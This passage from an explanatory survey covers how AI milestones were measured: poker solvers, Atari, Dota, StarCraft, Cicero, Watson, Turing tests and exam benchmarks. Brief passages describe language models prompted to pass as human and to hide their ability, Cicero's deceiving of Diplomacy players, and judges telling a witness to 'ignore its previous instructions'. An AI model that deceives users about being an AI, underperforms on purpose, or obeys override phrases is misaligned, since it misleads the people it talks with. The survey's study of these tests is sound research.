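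If you then play scissors and lose to rock, your regret rises by 1 for rock and by 2 for paper. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2 for rock, paper and scissors, so you next play them with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

The mix keeps changing sharply, and an opponent who knew your method could exploit every change. But if a program plays both sides and uses regret matching for each, the average of all its mixes approaches the equilibrium, which is a third each, although the last mix it tried may be far from it.

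Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which researchers introduced in 2007, applies this to games with many turns. It keeps separate regrets for each "information set", meaning everything a player knows when making a decision. Kuhn poker has 12 of these. "I have the 2 and my opponent has bet" is one information set, although it covers two real situations, because the opponent may have the 1 or the 3. The program goes through the game tree over and over, and at each information set it does the following:

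1. Choose a mix of actions by regret matching.
2. Work out what each action would earn on average if both players then followed their current mixes.
3. Subtract what the current mix earns, which gives the regret for each action.
4. Multiply the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to this point, and add it to the running total.

The probability in step 4 leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach that situation. This is the "counterfactual" part, and it lets the program learn about situations its current strategy would avoid.

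In Kuhn poker, both players start by choosing at random. When a player holding the 2 faces a bet, folding earns −1 and calling earns 0 on average, because the opponent is equally likely to have bet with the 1 or the 3. The current half-and-half mix earns −1/2, so the regret is +1/2 for calling and −1/2 for folding. The opponent bets only half the time, which halves these regrets to +1/4 and −1/4. On the next pass, the player with the 2 always calls. That makes bluffing with the 1 a bad idea, so the opponent bluffs less, which makes calling less attractive. Over many passes, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium where one bet in four is a bluff, without the programmers ever telling the program to bluff.

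### A nearly perfect strategy for limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, players each get two private cards, share up to five face-up cards, and bet in four rounds. "Limit" hold'em fixes the size of each bet. The two-player version is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, but it has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In the late 1990s, two researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

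In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em. They used a variant called CFR+, which never lets an action's total regret fall below zero, so the program can return to an action that has long looked bad as soon as it helps. The calculation took 1,579 passes through the game and 68.5 days on 200 computers, or 900 years on a single processor core.

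They measured how close they had come by calculating how much the strategy would lose to an opponent who knew it completely and replied perfectly. Researchers measure this in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. The strategy would lose 0.986, while a player who folds every hand loses 750, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizeable.

They had set the threshold for "essentially solved" at 1, because of how much luck there is in poker. Imagine that perfect opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of one hand typically varies by about 5 big blinds, so even over this lifetime, luck could hide an average advantage of

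1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds,

which is about one unit. The 1.64 corresponds to 95% confidence.

This is a stronger result than winning a match because the guarantee covers every possible opponent, so strange tactics like those that beat KataGo at Go can't work here. But an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit an opponent's bad habits, so a good professional might win more money from a weak player than it would.

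*AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that limit hold'em programs took 18 years to go from above average in 1997 to superhuman in 2015. The 2015 date is probably too late, since a program called Polaris beat a team of professionals in 2008.

### DeepStack and Libratus

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, so even the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for any computer to store a regret for each. Earlier programs solved a simplified game by rounding bets to standard sizes and treating similar hands as identical. One of them, Claudico, lost to professionals in 2015 by 91 units a hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that four such programs could be beaten by over 3,000 units a hand, four times what they would have lost by folding every time.

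DeepStack, developed in Alberta and Prague, works out a new strategy each time it acts. It uses CFR to look a few actions ahead and a neural network to estimate what happens after that. The network takes the probability of every hand each player might hold and returns a value for each hand, whereas AlphaGo's value network gave a single number for a position. DeepStack also records how likely it would have been to play as it has with each hand it might hold, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. It uses these records to keep each new strategy consistent with its earlier play, so that the opponent can't profit from the change.

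Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. It had three parts:

- a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game, which Libratus followed in the first two rounds of betting
- a solver that calculated a more detailed strategy for the later rounds during play, including replies to the opponent's exact bets
- a program that ran overnight and improved the blueprint's replies to bet sizes that the human players had used most

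Using only its blueprint, Libratus lost to the best previous program by 8 units a hand, give or take 15. When it also used the solver to calculate during play, it won by 63, give or take 28.

DeepStack played 33 professionals online in late 2016 and won by 492 units a hand over 44,852 hands. Libratus played four professionals over 20 days in January 2017 and won by 147 units a hand over 120,000 hands. Libratus's win is better evidence despite the smaller margin. DeepStack's opponents were self-described professionals, only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play, and the top prize was 5,000 Canadian dollars. Brown and Sandholm also object that these players did not specialise in two-player no-limit poker. The four who played Libratus did, and they shared $200,000 according to how well they played. Libratus beat each of them, and the chance of such a result from luck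 alone was about 1 in 5,000.

### Separating luck from skill

A better poker player can easily lose over thousands of hands. Claudico's match lasted 80,000 hands, and its heavy defeat was still only borderline statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to remove much of the effect of luck on results, and several later studies used it.

Each time a card appears, the method compares estimates of the program's average winnings before and after it. If the estimate rises from 2 big blinds to 10 on the last card, the method subtracts 8 big blinds from whatever the program goes on to win. If the card is unlucky, the method adds the drop back. These corrections average out to zero over all the cards that might have come, so poor estimates remove less of the luck but don't favour either side.

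Because the researchers know the probabilities in the program's mixed strategy, they can also correct for its random choices and average over the other hands it might have held. Together, these corrections reduce the number of hands needed to reach a conclusion by more than a factor of ten. For DeepStack, the margin barely changed, from 492 to 486, but it went from over 4 standard deviations above zero to over 20.

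But the estimates must be fixed in advance. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tuned the estimates to fit the published hands from a later poker match. They could then make all 14 players appear to win by more than 2,000 units a hand, which is impossible because every chip one player wins comes from another. They stress that the original analysis of the match was correct.

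### Pluribus and six-player poker

That match was a test of Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built with Facebook to play six-player no-limit hold'em, the most popular format. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects you from losing. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a game in which each player picks a point on a ring, trying to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, so if each player works out a different one, they will probably end up unevenly spaced.

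Pluribus's developers therefore gave up on guarantees and tried to build a program that won in practice. Pluribus also has a blueprint from CFR and self-play, and searches during a hand. To keep the search from settling on a predictable strategy, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, it lets each player continue in any of four ways: by following the blueprint, or by leaning towards folding, calling or raising. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144.

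In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It lost chips overall, but after the correction for luck, its estimated win rate was 48 units a hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second test, professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus.

| Test | Opponents | Margin for the program (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Standard error |
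|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | Pool of 13 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies, one professional | Darren Elias | 40 | 22 |
| Five copies, one professional | Chris Ferguson | 25 | 20 |
| Five copies, one professional | Linus Loeliger | 5 | 10 |

Facebook AI (2019) reported the result for Loeliger, which came too late for the scientific paper. Many people consider him the best in the world at this form of poker, and the margin between him and Pluribus was too small to show which was better. Pluribus was very probably better than the professionals as a group, but it is less clear whether it was superhuman.

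Elias thought its main strength was mixing strategies. People try to do the same, he said, but most can't do it in a truly random and consistent way.

### Atari: learning from the screen

The poker programs knew the rules and could simulate millions of hands. In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network, which learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, without being given the rules. It received only the picture on the screen, the score and the list of joystick actions. DeepMind used the same design for every game but trained a separate copy on each.

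The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future score from taking action a when the screen shows s, with later points counting for less. After each action, training moves this estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the points just scored, γ is a number slightly below 1, s′ is the new screen and the maximum is over the next possible actions a′. Points therefore raise the estimate for the action just before them, then for the one before that, and so on. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the system learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall.

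The system reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, on a scale where random play counts as zero. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, and the system for the equivalent of 38 days. On Montezuma's Revenge, the system did no better than random play. The player must cross a room full of traps to score any points, and moving the joystick at random almost never gets the player across, so the system had nothing to learn from.

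Agent57, which DeepMind announced in 2020, beat the standard human score on every game in a larger set of 57. Its training gave it extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and adjusted how much it explored and how far ahead it looked. The hardest game took nearly 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of non-stop play at normal speed. The human scores still came from a tester with limited practice, and the best human players score much higher on many games. Agent57 showed that one method could handle a wide variety of games, but not that the method was superhuman at them or could learn as quickly as a person.

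### OpenAI Five: teamwork over a long game

Dota 2 is a battle between two teams of five, in which each player controls one character, or "hero", and can see only part of the map. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per hero in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

Five copies of one network each controlled a hero, with no way to send each other messages. OpenAI encouraged them to cooperate by changing the reward. Each hero received

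(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward,

and τ rose during training, so the heroes first learned to look after themselves and later to make sacrifices for the team. They trained by self-play for ten months, which amounted to about 45,000 years of Dota.

OpenAI's Dota 2 system lost two exhibition games to strong teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. But these games used only 17 of more than 100 heroes, which removed much of the variety that human teams have to prepare for. The system also received information about the game as numbers instead of reading it off a screen.

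### AlphaStar and the argument about fairness

StarCraft II players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time, with most of the map hidden. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. It then played against a league of other versions of itself, some of which DeepMind had trained to find its weaknesses.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Critics pointed out that it could see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. It could also click with perfect precision. DeepMind answered that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than a professional. But that average included short bursts during battles that no human could match, and many of a professional's clicks are redundant. DeepMind then trained a version that had to use the camera, and Komincz beat it in their only game, which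 is too little evidence to show how much the camera mattered.

People hoped StarCraft would test planning with incomplete information. But a program that controls each soldier with superhuman speed can win with a mediocre plan, so its victories are weaker evidence that it plans well. In chess, by contrast, few people thought it unfair that Deep Blue calculated faster than Kasparov, because chess was supposed to test calculation.

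DeepMind accepted tighter limits, including the camera view and a cap on actions in any five seconds, and entered AlphaStar anonymously on the public European ladder in July 2019. Its opponents had agreed that they might be matched against it. By the end of August it ranked above 99.8% of players. The ladder results were much better evidence than the first matches, but they showed a lower level of skill. David Churchill, a computer scientist who runs StarCraft tournaments for programs, said AlphaStar was not close to a world champion.

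Brown and Sandholm observe that people learned to beat both the Dota and StarCraft systems with more experience. They suggest this may be because the systems' training methods, unlike CFR in two-player poker, are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

### Cicero: negotiating with people

In Diplomacy, seven players compete to control Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Self-play alone prepares a program poorly for human opponents, because copies of the program can develop habits that people don't share or understand.

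Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, combined a language model with a planner. The planner predicted what each player would do, partly from the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. Across 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

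Cicero's success at Diplomacy seems to have come largely from good tactics rather than negotiation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games and found that Cicero usually outplayed people but was much weaker at persuading and deceiving them. Diplomacy was a less direct test of negotiation than it first appeared, because a player with good enough moves can do well without being very persuasive.

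### The games that took longer

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges an army of 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. It has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The pieces can be hidden in so many arrangements that the search methods used in poker were impractical. DeepMind's DeepNash did not use search and instead learned an approximate equilibrium by self-play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it was the first program to reach the level of human experts, and it ranked third on the Gravon games site. The best human players stayed ahead of programs until November 2025, when Sokota and colleagues announced one that was far better than they were. It used search and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

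Training a program to play real-time strategy games now takes less computing power too. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four graphics processors. Generals.io is an online war game with a hidden map, and is far simpler than StarCraft. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. The 32–18 score is less conclusive, since two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in fifteen.

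Bridge, played in full, seems to be the best-known card game at which machines have yet to beat the top players. In 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions in Paris, winning 67 of 80 sets of deals. But the organisers left out the bidding, in which partners describe their hands to each other through a code that their opponents are entitled to understand. NooK and the champions also played the same cards against the same computer opponents, rather than against each other.

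## What did quiz shows and the Turing test measure?

A program playing chess, poker or Dota 2 chooses from a fixed set of possible actions, but a question in ordinary English comes with no list of possible answers. After Deep Blue's victory, IBM wanted another contest that would attract as much public interest and be useful to its business customers, who had huge collections of documents and no good way to get precise answers out of them. Around 2007 it chose *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, *Building Watson*, 2010).

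Three contestants play on a board of 30 clues in six categories. The host reads a clue, and the first contestant to press a buzzer responds. A correct response earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses the same amount.

The clues can be about anything. In a sample of 20,000, IBM's team found 2,500 different words for the kind of thing the contestant had to name, such as a river, a king or a chess manoeuvre. The 200 most common words covered less than half of the sample. Their program, Watson, could simply look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of the clues. Many clues also involve wordplay. In the category "Rhyme Time", for example, the place where Pelé stores his ball is a "soccer locker".

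Contestants also need to judge which clues they can answer. If a program that can answer 40% of clues correctly can identify exactly which ones, it can attempt half the board and get 80% of those clues right. If it can't distinguish them from the rest, it will get 40% right however few it attempts. IBM's existing question-answering system, one of the best of its day, got 13% of Jeopardy! clues right, and 47% of the few on which its confidence was highest. The human baseline came from nearly 2,000 past games, whose winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered an average of 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right.

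### How Watson answered a clue

One of the IBM team's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson dealt with a clue like this in six steps:

1. Parse the clue. Watson analysed the grammar to find the word that the answer should replace, here "He", and what the clue says about it.
2. Find candidates. It searched its own store of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, without using the internet, and extracted several hundred possible answers. "Nixon" and "Ford" would both be among them.
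3. Gather evidence. After a quick filter had cut the list to about 100, it searched again for passages that mentioned each candidate along with words from the clue. One such passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."
4. Score the evidence. More than 50 separate programs did this. Those that only matched words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, since the passage names both. Another compared the grammar of the clue and the passage, and marked Ford down because Ford had given the pardon.
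5. Estimate confidence. A statistical model, which IBM had trained on old clues with known answers, combined the scores into a probability that each candidate was right.
6. Decide whether to buzz.

Suppose Watson's confidence in its best answer is c, and the clue is worth D dollars. Buzzing changes its score on average by

cD − (1 − c)D = (2c − 1)D,

which is positive if c is above 1/2. But staying silent has a cost too, because an opponent will probably answer correctly and gain ground. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, calculate that an average human contestant should buzz early in the game at any confidence above about 43%. If both opponents have already tried and failed, the threshold goes back up to 50%. Near the end it depends on the scores. A player with slightly less than half the leader's total may have to buzz on the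 last ordinary clue with almost any answer, because otherwise the leader can no longer lose.

An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. IBM cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over about 2,500 processor cores.

### The 2011 match

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, probably the two best human players ever, in a two-game match that aired in February 2011. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Two games are a very small sample, especially in a quiz where contestants can bet everything on one clue, so Watson's practice record is better evidence. In late 2010 it won 39 of 55 games against people who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions.

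Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game, when the category was US cities and the correct response was Chicago. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* records that it answered "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks indicating very low confidence. Watson would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue, but every contestant has to answer the final one.

Critics objected mainly to the buzzer. Contestants may press it only after a light comes on, and anyone who presses too early must wait half a second to try again. In *How Watson "sees," "hears," and "speaks" to play Jeopardy!*, Gondek (2010) explains that a member of the show's staff turned the light on when the host finished reading. Watson received an electronic signal at that moment and pressed its button with an electromagnet. On the second night it beat its opponents to the buzzer 24 times out of 30, according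 to the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011). Jennings wrote in Slate that even among humans, the player who is fastest on the buzzer wins more games than the one who thinks fastest.

Watson's clearest advantage over the human champions was speed, and the match does not show that it knew more than they did. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that the ten best human players try to answer about 86% of clues and get 91.5% of those right. In 2010, Watson was right about 85% of the time when it attempted 70% of clues, though it improved before the match. The team estimated that Watson would win the buzzer 70% of the time when both champions were also trying, compared with one third for an equally fast player. But speed alone would not have been enough, since IBM's older system could have won every buzz and still lost money on most clues.

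Watson also received each clue as text, because it could not see or hear. This probably didn't give it much of a head start, since the humans could read the clue on the board. But it did spare Watson the task of seeing or hearing the clue, and IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound. Being unable to hear was also a handicap when Jennings wrongly gave the 1920s as the decade of the first crossword, because Watson then buzzed in and gave the same answer.

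### Watson in medicine

The day after the match, Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported that IBM planned to use Watson for medical diagnosis next. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system to recommend cancer treatments, then shelved it in 2016 before doctors had used it on patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by another Watson cancer product, which doctors had trained partly on invented patients. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

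Watson's win at Jeopardy! was good evidence that a machine could answer factual questions, but poor evidence that it could advise a doctor. Its method carried over to other quizzes. On a standard set of simpler factual questions, it got 51% right before the engineers adapted it and 67% afterwards, which was nearly as good as its Jeopardy! performance. But Jeopardy! had supplied thousands of old clues, each with one agreed answer, for training Watson and checking its results. Cancer doctors work from untidy notes and conflicting studies, and often nobody ever finds out whether a different treatment would have been better.

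### Turing's imitation game

Conversation has no answer key, so Turing's 1950 test used a human judge. He started from a party game in which a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room. The interrogator tries to work out which is the woman, and the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later versions drop gender and ask the interrogator to tell a person from a machine.

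Turing also predicted that in about 50 years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had far more storage than that, but no program had fulfilled the prediction. Many people have since treated fooling 30% of judges as the pass mark. *Who are you?*, a paper on a version of the game that involves imitating particular people, points out that this figure was part of Turing's forecast, not his criterion for passing.

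The confusion mattered in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Ten of 30 judges had taken it for a human after five-minute conversations. That was just above the 30% figure, but well short of being as convincing as a person. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which gave the judges an innocent explanation for its odd grammar and ignorance. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that a machine will pass, tried the program and was not impressed, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

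### Language models take the test

Two cognitive scientists made a more convincing claim in 2025 and published the full study the following year as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows and had five minutes to decide which was which. The participants, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, took turns as interrogator and human witness. They played 1,023 games, typically with only eight messages in a conversation.

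The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts, or sets of instructions. Both told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. The "persona" prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows written rules. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so 50% would mean interrogators did no better than guessing.

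| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators chose it over the real person nearly three times out of four. ELIZA's scores show that the interrogators weren't just guessing. They also show how low the supposed 30% pass mark was in 2014, since ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of it among the online workers.

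The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result, because every AI system needs some instruction and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. Bergen concedes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models seem better at appearing human than at working out what that requires. The human participants didn't get similar coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too.

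The three-party Turing test, in which the interrogator compares a machine directly with a person, is harder for the machine to pass than the two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and can call every witness human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* used the two-party version. Interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time, and real people 71% of the time.

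### Does passing show intelligence?

Turing thought that typed conversation could test almost any field of human activity. He reasoned that if an interrogator who can ask about anything can't tell the machine from the person, there are no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

In practice, interrogators rarely test intelligence. In Jones and Bergen's study, 61% of games included small talk, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Language models had been passing difficult exams since 2023, so a good answer no longer suggested that a witness was human. Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something. A capable model therefore has to hide some of its ability, because it would lose if it answered every question brilliantly. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI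 would not be so rude.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and is at most indirect evidence of intelligence. They also argue that a machine can't succeed with superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. This argument only partly rules out tricks, because the result depends on how well each witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and of an AI, and both ideas can change. If most people knew that chatbots pose as shy teenagers who use slang, GPT-4.5's score might fall without the model getting any worse.

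The result also depends on who is judging. Undergraduates, who could ask each other about life on campus, did better than the online workers against every system. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that the earlier passes all involved conversations in English with participants in the United States. It therefore reports a test in Finnish, which was expected to be harder because models have less Finnish text to learn from, but a language model passed there too. It also describes a test among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about the physical experience of climbing. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies for ordinary interrogators. Perhaps such questions only work when the interrogator has had the experience and can judge the answer.

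Longer conversations might also help the interrogator. Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 15-minute games and a new group of online workers, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. When the models used the persona, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56% of the time, while ELIZA fell to 17%. LLaMa, the only language model tested at both lengths, had scored 65% among online workers in the shorter games, but the drop could easily be chance. Tripling the length of the games was not enough to expose either model, but the interrogators were still amateurs who had no practice at the task and were not paid for accuracy.

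### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on a much stricter test in 2002. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, put the stake at $20,000, which will go to a charity on the winner's side. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out, work like this:

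- A committee with one member from each side and a third in the middle chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
- Each judge interviews the machine and all three foils by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. Everyone may invent a life story.
- Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
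- To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. Its median rank must also be at least as high as those of two of the foils.

The second condition is fairly demanding because even if the judges could not tell the four candidates apart and ranked them at random, the machine could fail up to half the time by chance. A session includes at least three such trials, but the rules do not specify how many the machine must pass.

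Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longer games, and the committee is free to choose expert judges. An expert would have time to type something bizarre or tell the witness to ignore its previous instructions. These methods worked best in the short games, but few of the amateurs thought of them. Kapor expected to win because he thought a machine without a body or a human life could not keep passing as human under close questioning. The climbers' test gives that view some support, but the Finnish test counts against it.

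As of December 2026, nobody seems to have held a session under these rules, so the bet remains open. Some forecasting questions about general AI now include a similarly long Turing test. Stronger models than the ones that passed the short tests are now available, and one of them might well do better over two hours. Its developers would probably have to train it to pass as human, though, because companies mostly train their chatbots to admit to being AI.

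## Are standardised exams a good test of human-level ability?

An exam has an answer key, so its result depends less on who is judging than a Turing test's does. Exams also seemed to avoid some weaknesses of games. They are far broader than chess, and it looked hard to write a program that could pass one and do nothing else. Examiners had already tried their questions on people, sometimes millions, so a machine's score could be compared with human scores.

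### From university entrance to Humanity's Last Exam

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics set out to build a program that could win a place at the University of Tokyo by 2021. The team, led by the mathematician Noriko Arai, found that it could tackle the exam with a specialised program for each subject. The mathematics program translated questions into formal logic and solved them with computer algebra, while the history program looked for matching passages in textbooks. In 2016 the combined system, the Todai Robot, scored 525 out of 950 on a mock version of the national entrance exam, placing it in roughly the top quarter of candidates. That was enough for many Japanese universities but not for the University of Tokyo. The team gave up the goal that year because the programs could not understand what they read.

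The Allen Institute for AI used school science exams as its test. A typical question asks which piece of equipment would best separate iron filings from black pepper. In 2016 the institute ran a contest for programs that could answer questions for 13- and 14-year-olds, and the winner got 59% right. Three years later the institute's own program, Aristo, got over 90% on New York's exam for that age group and 83% on the one for school leavers. Most of the improvement came from adding language models. Aristo answered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Its developers described its progress as a rise from an F to an A, but didn't compare its scores with those of students on the same questions.

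In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They used it to test general language models rather than programs built for the purpose. Each question has four options, so random guessing averages 25%. Non-specialist crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the largest version of GPT-3 scored 44%. The usual figure for experts, 89.8%, is an estimate based largely on the 95th-percentile scores of people who had sat the original exams, rather than a score achieved by a group of experts.

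When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it tested the model on dozens of exams written for people and said it had not trained the model specially for any of them. GPT-4 reached the 93rd percentile on the reading and writing half of the SAT, an American college admission test, and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, which graduate schools use. On the GRE's writing section it reached only the 54th. GPT-3.5 scored close to the pass mark of about 60% on the US medical licensing exam, and by 2025 the best models were getting about 95% on questions in the same style.

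Researchers responded by writing harder questions. For GPQA, released in November 2023, people with or working towards doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions in their own fields. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question. GPT-4 got 39%.

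Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the specialists scored 81.2%. That baseline is probably too high, because a question generally got into the subset only if specialists had answered it correctly, which raised their average. When OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates to answer the same questions, they scored about 70%.

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions from about a thousand contributors. The questions range from translating an ancient Palmyrene inscription to counting the tendons that a small hummingbird bone supports. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low scores at release. They did not measure a human baseline for the whole exam, and it is unclear who could have sat it.

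| Test | Human baseline | Leading model at release | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | 34.5% for crowd workers; 89.8% estimated for experts | 44% | About 92% (2024) |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | 81.2% for specialists | 39% | 93% (2025) |
| MMLU-Pro (2024), a harder version of MMLU | None | 73% | 91.2% (early 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | None | Under 10% | 38.3% (2025) |

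The scores from 2025 and 2026 come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released much stronger models since, so these figures are a minimum for late 2026. The company Artificial Analysis ranks models with an index that combines several tests. The version shown on *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, its page about a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, still included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. For a later version, the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both as "legacy" tests, along with MMLU-Pro, and the index uses only a 1,000-question selection from Humanity's Last Exam.

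### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The most famous exam result is GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. The exam has 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for six essays and two practical writing tasks. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) reported that GPT-3.5 did much better than guessing on the multiple-choice half but would not have passed it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) reported total scores of 213 for GPT-3.5, around the 10th percentile, and 298 for GPT-4, around the 90th.

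A score of 298 is a comfortable pass even in Arizona, which had a high passing score of 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. The percentile is much more doubtful. Martínez (2024) tried to trace its source in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source. The researchers who ran the test for OpenAI mentioned, in a footnote, a chart from "a recent exam administration". The closest match Martínez found was a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts 300 at the 90th percentile.

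Most law graduates sit the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam, so GPT-4's percentile came from comparing it mostly with people who had already failed. Repeaters get much lower marks. On Illinois's chart for July, the same score is at the 68th percentile.

Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would compare with people taking the exam for the first time. Their average is 287.6. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution (the usual bell curve) and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, so GPT-4 was

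(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.3

standard deviations above average. About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

To compare GPT-4 with people who went on to qualify, he removed everyone who scored under 270, the most common pass mark. That is about 31 in every 100 first-time candidates. GPT-4 scored higher than 62 of the original 100, including those 31, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48%, which is the figure its own table gives for a score of 300.)

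| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
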